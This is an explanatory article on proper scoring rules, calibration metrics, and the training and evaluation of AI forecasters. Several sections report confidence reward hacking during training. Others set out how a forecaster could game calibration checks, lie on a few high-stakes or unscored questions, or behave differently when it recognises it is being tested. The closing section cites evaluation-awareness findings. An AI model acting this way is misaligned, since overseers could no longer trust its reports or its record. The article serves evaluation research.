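Forecasters gain from learning more, but the gain may not cover the cost. Telling the 80% days from the 20% days lowers the expected loss by 0.09, which is worth $9 a day at $100 per point. If a forecaster needs $20 a day of satellite images to tell them apart, they will do better to skip the images and say 50% every day.

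### Contests with a single prize

Strictly proper scores encourage honesty when forecasters care about their expected score, but many forecasters care about finishing first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one event. The first forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, so they believe they have a 20% chance of winning. If they report 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%. A contestant who wants the prize will accept the resulting increase in expected Brier loss from 0.16 to 0.1825.

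People do this in practice. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games told Kaggle, the data science platform that ran it, that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest that picks its winner without randomising cannot make honesty strictly better than every other report. For a given set of rival forecasts, such a contest can divide the possible outcomes into wins and losses in only finitely many ways. A forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some different reports must win on exactly the same outcomes.

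Their solution is a lottery between the two forecasters, in which each one's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between the rival's Brier loss and their own. In the example, if the event happens, the honest forecaster who said 80% has a 48.5% chance of winning and the one who said 90% has a 51.5% chance. Both now want to minimise their expected loss, so both report honestly, but the prize goes almost at random. With many independent events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance that the most accurate forecaster wins the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

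In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that lotteries add noise to contests that are already noisy. They propose scoring each forecaster against the most accurate combination of the rivals' forecasts instead of the outcomes. On real forecasting data, this method predicted forecasters' later performance more reliably than the usual ranking did. But the method is so complicated that they find its incentives hard to analyse directly.

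*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding questions to an ordinary contest may not make honesty the best strategy, although many organisers have assumed it would. Suppose each event has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening. Only one contestant knows which, and the others always say 50%. If the informed contestant is honest, they win as long as fewer than 30% of the events turn out the unlikely way. If they say 70% and 30% instead, they win as long as fewer than 40% do. Their expected Brier loss rises from 0.09 to 0.13, but they are more likely to win. This incentive to hedge does not disappear as the number of events grows.

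The informed leader thus understates what they know, while weaker contestants exaggerate in the hope of a lucky win. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay close to honest when each thinks they have a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the events. These conditions are more likely in a contest with a moderate number of questions, because in a very long one the better forecaster builds a clear lead.

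Gambling is more attractive when questions are related. Paleka and colleagues describe a benchmark about American politics in 2025, with forecasts made in 2023, when the presidential election looked like a coin toss. Suppose many events each have a 90% chance if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% for all of them and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes the first party will win and says 90% for all of them. If that party wins, the gambler scores 0.09 and goes to the top of the ranking. If it loses, the gambler scores 0.73. The average of 0.41 is much worse than the honest score, but a benchmark covering one election shows only one of the two results.

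### Forecasts that change the outcome

The derivation at the start of this section assumed that the forecast does not affect p. Suppose instead that a newspaper publishes a forecast of the probability of a bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or more, they panic and the chance is 90%.

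Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both accurate, and a newspaper that made either forecast about many such banks would be calibrated. The expected Brier loss is also the same for both, 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, so the newspaper would not improve its expected score by choosing the forecast that keeps the banks open.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study a smoother version, in which a forecast of r produces a bank run with probability

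f(r) = r − (3/2)(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

They call a forecast a fixed point if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. Here the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, and none of them gives the best Brier score. A forecast of 100% produces a run 94.6% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%. To get the best score, the newspaper would have to exaggerate the danger and make a run more likely. A calibration check on many banks could detect the exaggeration, but a forecast of 90% would pass.

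Even when a forecast only weakly influences the outcome, an honest forecast may not get the best expected score. Suppose that 80% is the only accurate forecast of some event, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the event's chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 80% has an expected loss of 0.16. A forecast of 90% raises the chance to 82% and lowers the expected loss to 0.154. Near the accurate forecast, a small misreport of size d adds only d² to the expected loss, while making the outcome more predictable reduces the loss in proportion to d. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the scale. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influences, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

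For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the expert's best report as close to accurate as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But these rules must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. An expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 67% and only a few cents for the same error near 50%. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that no rule can provide the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes. Even for yes-or-no events, the expert may prefer one accurate forecast to another. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) had earlier shown that strictly proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model that also includes audits.

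Alternatively, the forecaster can look for a good score by treating the current chance of the event as given, making the best forecast for it, seeing how people react, and repeating. In the first bank example, a newspaper that starts at 40% finds that the chance of a run is 10%, moves its forecast to 10%, and stays there. One that starts at 70% ends at 90%. Both end up honest, and neither has chosen its forecast to make the world more predictable. But whether the bank is likely to face a run depends on the newspaper's first forecast.

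Some events have no accurate forecast, such as the resignation of the minister who resigns exactly when the forecast is below 50%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that an accurate forecast does exist if the forecaster predicts the outcome given observable facts that, once fixed, leave the forecast with no effect on it. For the bank, one such fact might be how depositors respond to the news. Ordinary proper scores still generally fail to elicit the accurate forecast. One proposed remedy ties the forecaster's score to the user's own gains and losses, and another directly estimates how far the forecast is from the true probabilities.

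Forecasts that depend on a decision create a further problem, because the decision-maker sees the result of only the chosen option and can't score the forecasts for the others. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which a good result has a 50% chance under one plan and a 25% chance under another. If the adviser reports these chances honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first plan, and the adviser's expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If the adviser falsely says that the first plan has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker chooses the second, and the adviser's expected loss falls to 0.56 because the result is easier to predict.

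Hudson proposes asking at least two advisers and giving each one their own score minus the average score of the others. An adviser then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker towards a predictable plan, because that makes forecasting easier for everyone. Hudson proves that a decision-maker who acts on the most favourable forecast for each plan will, in every equilibrium, choose the best plan and receive honest forecasts about it. The main theorem assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities.

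## How AI forecasters are trained and tested

A language model forecasts by writing a probability as text, usually after some reasoning. Developers can train it by scoring its answers to questions whose outcomes are already known but hidden from it. Training pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, so if the scoring method has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it.

### Training on resolved events

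Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five strictly proper scoring rules as training rewards. They used each rule to train a separate copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a language model anyone can download, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before March 1, 2026. The model was given summaries of articles published up to a cutoff date, and the outcomes came from later articles.

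For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. The training program scored all eight and made the better-than-average ones more likely in future. Suppose two answers say 60% and 40%, and the event happens. Their Brier losses are 0.16 and 0.36, so the first is 0.10 better than their average and the second is 0.10 worse. The model then shifts towards reasoning like the first. A single outcome can shift the model the wrong way, since events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. Over thousands of questions, updates based on a strictly proper score favour accurate probabilities on average.

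The researchers then tested each copy on 965 new questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes. The table shows the untrained model, two of the trained copies, and a constant forecast of 28.5% for comparison. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
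|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Trained with the logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| 28.5% for every question | 0.204 | 0 | 0.5 |

The constant forecast's Brier score is 0.285 · 0.715, or about 0.204. It has the best ECE in the table but the worst Brier score and AUC. A developer who chose between these forecasters by ECE would pick the constant forecast, even though it gives every question the same probability.

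Nobody could have known the 28.5% figure in advance, but it was close to the 27.0% of training questions that resolved yes. A model that forecast 27.0% on every question would have had an ECE of 0.015, about a third of the log-trained copy's, but its Brier score would still have been 0.204.

Training with the Brier score roughly doubled the model's lead over the constant forecast, from 0.018 to 0.039. The ECE fell by about half while the AUC rose only slightly, which suggests that much of the gain came from better-calibrated probabilities on questions the model could already rank by likelihood.

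The Brier-trained and log-trained copies differ only slightly, and when Turtel and colleagues repeated both training runs from three random starting points, the differences in overall performance varied from run to run. A statistical breakdown of the errors gave more consistent results, with more information about the outcomes in the Brier-trained copy's forecasts and less random scatter in the log-trained copy's.

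A strictly proper reward can still train a model badly. One of the five rules, called Beta(8,8), gives nearly all its weight to forecasts around 50%. Its penalty for saying 15% when the true chance is 5% is less than a two-hundredth of its penalty for saying 60% when the true chance is 50%. Fewer than three in ten questions resolved yes, so many forecasts belonged well below 50%, where the rule gives little weight. The copy trained with it ended with an ECE of 0.095, not much better than the untrained model's.

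In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that in some training setups, rewards based only on outcomes may encourage models to report base rates. Outcomes are noisy, and a model learns how often the answer is "yes" much sooner than it learns which news stories matter. All five of Turtel and colleagues' model copies had an AUC of at least 0.73, so none of them gave every question the same probability.

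### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Most research on calibration rewards uses questions that already have an answer, such as maths problems. The model gives its answer and states how likely it is to be right, so the confidence is a forecast of its own success. Developers usually train such models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

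reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

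Damani and colleagues tested this on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| RLCR's answers with a constant confidence of 62.1% | 62.1% | 0 | 0.235 | 0.50 |

The first row shows the scores a model would get by claiming near-certainty about every answer. RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, but the constant confidence in the last row, added here for comparison, has an even lower ECE. RLCR's Brier score is 0.02 to 0.03 better than the constant's. This modest lead reflects how RLCR's confidence varies between answers, which helps a user decide which ones to double-check.

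Some strictly proper scores are not safe replacements for the Brier penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that deliberately answers wrongly and states 0% confidence gets a reward of 0. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. Whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model gets a higher average reward by deliberately answering wrongly.

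*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that RLCR with a logarithmic penalty often produced a model that stated extremely low confidence and refused to answer. Such a model is almost perfectly calibrated because its stated confidence is close to zero and it is almost never correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this behavior "confidence reward hacking" and derives conditions under which a reward prevents it.

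Several research groups found that confidence stayed bunched on a few values even with the Brier penalty. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems with RLCR. During training, the ECE fell but the AUC did not rise. Accuracy was 39% lower on a harder set of test problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10% lower.

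Their explanation is that a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries. Before training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers. Suppose a model gives 95% in 99 answers out of 100 and 60% in the other. In a group of eight answers, there is a 92% chance that all eight have a confidence of 95%, which leaves the training program no other confidence to compare. Even when a 60% appears and scores well, its rarity limits how much the update can change the model.

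*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a model's average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% over 437 training steps with an RLCR-style reward, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so better settings might have worked.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, counted how many cut-offs a user could choose from when deciding which answers to accept. A model trained with RLCR allowed 15 on maths problems and 12 on programming problems, while their own method allowed 372 and 932. Their method reads the confidence from the relative probability the model gives to two reserved symbols, instead of having the model write a number.

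A forecaster can be informative while using few values, since the most refined forecaster gives only 0% or 100%. In Fan and colleagues' maths tests, the AUC was 0.64 before training and 0.83 with RLCR. In Wang and colleagues' final comparison, the corresponding figures were 0.72 and 0.82, despite the flat curve during training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), which uses a reward algebraically the same as RLCR's, found that after training the model gave low confidence to most of its wrong answers. So the Brier reward does not itself favour near-constant confidence. A model that settles on near-constant confidence earns less reward than it could, probably because its training explored too little.

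To widen the exploration, Wang and colleagues first train the model on examples whose confidences cover the whole scale. On subjects unlike those in the training set, this step alone improved calibration, cutting the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but made the confidences less informative, lowering the AUC from 0.66 to 0.61. Someone checking only the ECE would have missed the second change. Adding RLCR brought the ECE down to 0.18 and the AUC up to 0.71.

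A trained forecaster's stated confidence may also leave out information that the model contains. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a language model trained to forecast. They fitted small classifiers, called probes, to the model's internal activity to estimate whether each forecast would be right. The probes' estimates had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's stated confidence.

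The researchers also removed news articles from the model's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match. None of this proves that the model was dishonest. The probes learned from outcomes, so they could correct errors that the model could not detect.

### ECE and reliability diagrams

Researchers usually calculate a model's ECE with 10 or 15 equal bins and often plot a reliability diagram beside it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows how badly ECE can rank sources of confidence. Small language models answered 842 factual and maths questions, getting 28% right. They described their confidence in words, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers turned into probabilities. The researchers compared this source of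 confidence with a probe and with agreement among ten sampled answers.

| Source of confidence | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The ranking by ECE is the exact reverse of the ranking by Brier score. Stated confidence did well on ECE because it stayed near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50%. The difference in ECE also depended on the number of bins: the probe's ECE was clearly higher than stated confidence's with 15 bins, but the two were almost equal with 10.

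Turtel and colleagues plot a histogram of the forecasts under the reliability diagram. If a forecaster always gives the base rate, all the forecasts fall in a single bar, but the histogram does not help detect merged forecasts because they look just like honest uncertainty.

Developers can also lower the ECE after training, as Guo and colleagues did with image classifiers. The simplest methods leave the order of the forecasts, and so the AUC, unchanged. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts forecasts with a small language model that reads both the question and the original forecast. This model learned from 7,824 resolved questions on Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and from how closely the human forecasters had agreed. Because it reads the question, it can reorder the forecasts, and the human data improved its AUC. We can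 infer little about the original forecaster from a low ECE in such a system.

### Proper scores on live questions

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* describes ForecastBench, which continuously collects open questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public datasets. Language models and people submit probabilities, and the organisers score them as the questions resolve. Prophet Arena does the same for events traded on prediction markets. It collects forecasts at several times before each event and reports accuracy, calibration and the money a user could have made.

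*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) quotes early ForecastBench results that compared language models with two groups of people. The models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. "Superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096 and the general public scored 0.121. The best models scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the human crowd's forecast. Seeing that forecast closed most of the gap between the models and the public, so a good score on market questions may partly reflect other people's knowledge.

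Comparing a forecaster with the best single model can be too easy a test. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* used ForecastBench data from 70 forecasting systems, sorted into 16 groups so that the systems in each group had answered the same questions. In 11 of the groups, some combination of two weaker systems beat the strongest one. The best individual forecasts had therefore left out information that was available elsewhere, and an examiner can set a harder test by comparing a forecaster with such combinations.

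*Evolving with Open Worlds* reports on EvoForesight, a system that ranked first for three consecutive weeks on FutureX, a live benchmark with new questions every week. The researchers also wrote questions each day from 125 news websites about events that would resolve the next day. They tested 23 combinations of language model and supporting software, and accuracy on the choice questions varied little, from 69.5% to 73.8%. The most accurate system, at 73.8%, had a worse Brier score (0.351) than EvoForesight's forecaster (0.331), which used the same language model and was 73.0% accurate.

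Daily results also give a forecaster the regular feedback it needs to repair its calibration record. EvoForesight already learns from resolved outcomes to improve its forecasts. A system rewarded for its running ECE could use the same feedback to cancel past errors. A system rewarded by Brier score would have no reason to do this, because each forecast is scored separately and a new error cannot offset an old one.

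### Base rates and market prices as comparators

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, a September 2026 study, compared older Claude and Qwen models with the base rate on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The models received only the questions, with no news articles. The table shows results for questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025.

| Model | Brier score | Lead over the base rate |
|---|---|---|
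| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The four Claude models did clearly better than the base rate. The larger Qwen model's lead was too small to rule out luck, and the smaller one did worse than a forecaster who ignored the content of every question. The models had no news to read, so the figures measure what they could infer from general knowledge, not how well they forecast with research tools.

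A market price is a harder standard, because traders have already used the public information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract a model's Brier score from the score of the market price at the moment the model forecasts. They call the difference alpha. A model that copies the price gets exactly zero, even though its forecasts may be well calibrated and informative. In terms of Murphy's split, where the uncertainty term is the same for both, it equals

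alpha = (model's resolution − market's resolution) + (market's reliability − model's reliability)

In their live contest, each model publishes a coded fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals the numbers only after the deadline, so it cannot copy a rival's forecasts or change its own later. They calculate that an examiner needs about 350 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 0.02 over the market, and about four times as many for a lead of 0.01.

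### Replayed questions and leaked answers

Live questions take days or months to resolve, and the results go out of date as new models appear. Many researchers therefore use old questions and ask a model what it would have forecast before the event. But the model may find the answer by searching the web, where pages written after the event are easy to reach, or the answer may be in its training data. A newer model's training data may include the outcome of a question that was still unresolved when an older model was trained.

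Proper scores, like calibration checks, cannot detect leaked answers, because a forecaster that repeats a leaked answer is both perfectly calibrated and perfectly informative. In the Polymarket study, the base rate scored 0.216. A forecaster with no foresight that remembered 12% of the outcomes and gave the base rate for the rest would score about 0.88 · 0.216 = 0.190, which is as good as the Claude models.

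Some of the Claude models could have learned outcomes in training despite the study's cutoff date of June 30, 2025. The study treats that date as late enough for all of them, but it lists training data running to August 2025 for Opus 4.6 and to January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.1, whose data end in March 2025, is the only Claude model that could not have learned any of the outcomes in training, and it had the best score.

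If memory mattered a lot, the models should also have done much better on questions that resolved before 2025, but they did not. Opus 4.1 scored 0.211 on those and 0.183 on later ones. The researchers did find that heavily traded events were no harder than obscure ones in the earlier period but harder in the later one, as expected if models remember famous events. However, the larger Qwen model showed the same change, and the researchers say its training data covered neither period, so memory cannot be the whole explanation.

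In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) try to prevent both leaks. Their system searches a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and returns only those written before a chosen date, which in this test was the day before each prediction market closed. To limit leaks from memory, they chose models released before the test period began. They tested nine open-weight models on 216 Polymarket questions, with answers almost evenly divided between yes and no.

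Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, as its score improved from 0.234 to 0.179. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. When the archive contained only speculation about an event, reading it made forecasts worse.

These gains probably overstate how much search helps on a typical question. Ye and colleagues used a language model to look for posts supporting the side that eventually won, and kept only questions with strong evidence. This selection uses hindsight and excludes events on which the posts were misleading or uninformative.

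A frozen archive also lets the examiner know exactly what evidence the forecaster could read, and give the same evidence to a different model. If the second model assigns different probabilities to cases that the first treated as equally likely, the first either missed the difference or hid it. With live forecasts, the examiner rarely knows what the forecaster had read.

### Logical consistency checks

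An examiner can test some forecasts without waiting for the outcome, because the probabilities of related events must be consistent. ForecastBench includes questions that combine two events, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities, or in the first but not the second. Those two probabilities must add up to the probability of rain in the first city. Suppose a model assigns 40% to rain in both, 30% to rain only in the first, and 60% to rain in the first. The first two add up to 70%, not 60%, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

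The size of the mismatch is the profit a trader could make at the model's own prices. The trader would sell the two separate tickets for a total of 70 cents and buy the combined one for 60. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the trader keeps 10 cents. The prices of Dawid's coherent forecaster never allow such a trade.

A consistency check catches a model that reports the same base rate, say 30%, for every question. It gives 30% both to "Will the government fall?" and to "Will the government survive?", and those probabilities should add up to 100%. A model could pass the check by looking up how often governments fall, say 10% of the time, and answering 10% to the first question and 90% to the second, but its answers would contain no information specific to this government.

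Consistency does not require knowledge. Kadane's forecaster, who is coherent but wrong about the weather, would pass a consistency check. Merged forecasts can also be consistent. If the cover company says 60% for rain, it only has to say 40% for no rain. More generally, if it forms its groups first and then reports the average chance of every related event within the group, all its answers satisfy the laws of probability.

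The check is still useful for language models because they often answer each question separately. Damani and colleagues found that, across repeated answers to the same question, RLCR made models less likely to state high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. RLCR did not reward consistency directly. A model becomes more consistent when it learns to state accurate probabilities, but it can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

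### Market profit

A cruder test is also possible, which is to let models trade on prediction markets and measure their profits. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe an experiment called Prediction Arena, in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. Every model lost between 16% and 30.8% on the exchange Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov attribute the difference to the fact that profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill.

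Profit is not a strictly proper score. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and a model can buy or sell one contract. The model makes the same purchase and earns the same profit whether it forecasts a 61% or 95% chance, so the result shows only whether the forecast was above or below the price.

Luck can also look like skill for a long time. A trader who buys contracts at 95 cents on events that have a 95% chance of happening has no advantage over the market. The trader nevertheless has a 60% chance of winning the first ten trades and making a profit, though one loss would wipe out the gains from 19 wins.

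A trader's profit is also no evidence of what it tells other people. Suppose the market price of a rain contract is 50 cents every day. If the cover company bought or sold one contract a day on its true estimates of 80% and 20%, it would make about $30 in 100 days. Trading on its merged forecasts would earn about $15. The company can make the $30 and still publish the merged forecasts, since nobody requires it to trade on the numbers it gives the growers.

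### Which tests catch which cheats

The table applies these tests to a forecaster who repeats the base rate, one who knows nothing and repairs the calibration record, and one who, like the cover company, merges forecasts. The entries for replayed questions assume that no answers have leaked and that the examiner uses a proper score.

| Test | Base-rate reporter | Record-repairer | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
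| ECE and reliability diagrams | Passes, although a histogram shows a single bar | Passes if results arrive regularly | Passes, because each number matches the frequency in its group |
| Proper score compared with the base rate | Fails, because it has no lead | Fails, because cancelling errors does not sort the cases | Passes with a reduced lead (for the cover company, 0.22 against 0.25) |
| Proper score compared with market prices or experts | Fails if they know more than the base rate | Fails for the same reason | Fails only if they have the information it hides |
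| Replayed questions with a frozen archive | Fails, because the archive does not improve its score | Fails, because no results arrive while it is forecasting | Fails if another model separates the cases using the same evidence |
| Logical consistency | Fails if it gives one number to related questions, passes if it looks up a rate for each | Fails if it repairs the record for each question separately | Passes if it merges related questions in the same way |
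| Market profit | Makes nothing if prices already reflect the base rate | Has no reliable source of profit | Passes, because it can trade on its real estimates and publish others |

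## What a good record says about questions nobody can check

The scores in the previous section are averages over hundreds or thousands of forecasts. A forecaster that is honest on nearly all of them can lie about a few important ones, and the average will barely change. Other forecasts are never scored, because nobody learns the answer.

### Five lies in 10,000 forecasts

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 forecasts and gives a probability of 5% in 1,000 of them. Of these, 995 are honest. The other five are about dams that the system correctly believes have a 95% chance of failing within a year.

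If all 1,000 forecasts were honest, about 50 of the events would happen. With the five lies, the expected number is 995 · 0.05 + 5 · 0.95 = 54.5, so the expected frequency rises from 5% to 5.45%. This increase is smaller than the typical variation from chance, since the standard error for 1,000 forecasts is √(0.05 · 0.95/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points.

A strictly proper score does little better. Each lie adds (0.95 − 0.05)² = 0.81 to the expected Brier loss. Five lies add 4.05, which raises the average over 10,000 forecasts by about 0.0004. If the other 9,000 were honest forecasts of 20%, luck alone would typically move the average by 0.0024, six times as much. The logarithmic score penalizes such lies more heavily, but its average would rise by only 0.0013, while luck would typically move it by 0.0056.

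A longer record makes the five lies harder to find. With ten times as many honest forecasts, the lies would shift the frequency in the 5% group by a fifth of a standard error instead of two-thirds. The system could also remove the shift by merging. If it forecast 5% for 90 more events it knew to be impossible, the group's expected frequency would be exactly 5% again.

An examiner who knew which five forecasts to look at could catch the system almost at once by checking the five dams separately. If each dam really had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of four or more failures would be about 1 in 33,000. Because the system lied about these dams, the actual chance is 98%.

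### Checks within subgroups

One response is to check calibration within many groups of cases, which can overlap, such as old dams, dams in earthquake zones and recently inspected dams. This is like checking odd and even days separately in the alternating weather example. A forecaster is multicalibrated if, within every group on the examiner's list, the events it gave a probability of p happen in a fraction p of cases, up to a small tolerance.

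Outcome indistinguishability expresses a similar idea as a guessing game. For each case, the examiner simulates an outcome by tossing a coin weighted to match the forecast. The forecaster passes if no test on an agreed list can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones:

| Pr[test flags (case, forecast, real outcome)] − Pr[test flags (case, forecast, simulated outcome)] | ≤ ε

Suppose one test flags every old dam that failed after a forecast of 5%, and the record contains 20 old dams with that forecast, including the five lies. The simulation will produce one failure on average, while the real record will contain five or six. Tests like this one, which use the case, the forecast and the outcome, check for multicalibration. Stronger versions can also use the forecaster's answers about other cases, or its code.

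These checks work only if the groups are narrow enough. If the record contained 200 old dams with a forecast of 5%, the five lies would raise the expected frequency to 7.25%, which is only about 1.5 standard errors above the forecast and therefore weak evidence. But an examiner who divides the cases more finely soon runs out of data. Ten yes-or-no facts about each dam define 1,024 combinations, which is about the number of forecasts in the 5% group.

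Searching many groups also produces false alarms. About one in 390 groups of 20 honest 5% forecasts will contain five or more events by luck alone. An examiner who checked 1,000 such groups would expect two or three to look as suspicious as the old dams.

Subgroup checks protect people only in groups that the examiner can describe in advance and find resolved cases for. If a group's questions never resolve, there are no outcomes to compare with the forecasts, however well the examiner describes the group.

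### From checked questions to unchecked ones

Nobody can check the answers to many important questions. We can't observe whether a patient who had surgery would have recovered without it, or whether a negotiator was sincere. Other questions, such as what effects a policy will have 80 years from now, will be answered too late to help.

A forecaster's record on questions people can check is a reason to trust it on questions nobody can check only if it treats both kinds alike. People who rely on forecasts for uncheckable questions often assume this when they reason that the forecaster has been right about everything they could check. But a forecaster that is always honest and one that is honest only when it expects someone to score the answer have identical records, so no statistic calculated from those records can distinguish them.

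A strictly proper score also gives forecasters less incentive to be honest when a question is unlikely to be scored. A forecaster who believes 95% but says 5% raises their expected Brier loss by 0.81 if the question is certain to be scored, but by only 0.0081 if they think it has a 1% chance of being scored.

Random audits help when the answers are hard to find, but not when they are impossible to find. Suppose an examiner investigates 100 of 1,000 questions, chosen at random after the forecaster has answered them all with 5%. If 200 of those answers were lies about events that had a 95% chance, about 23 events in the sample would have happened, instead of the five expected from honest answers. If only five answers were lies, there would be a 59% chance that the sample contained none of them.

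### Whether AI models recognise tests

A good record is weakest as evidence about questions nobody can check if the forecaster can tell which questions will be scored. Language models now often consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that help people catch misbehaving AI systems were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news article about the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test before its release. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

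The 96% figure does not show that the model can tell tests from real use. If it also considered that it might be in a test in 96% of real conversations, that thought would not help it tell the two apart. The model could also consider the possibility without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates the ability to recognise a test from "evaluation invariance", which means behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in one. Only evaluation invariance would justify extending a good test record to other questions.

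Some evidence connects a model's recognition of a test to its behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored their findings. The scores linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had listed a related limitation, that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

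Better results from newer models are hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

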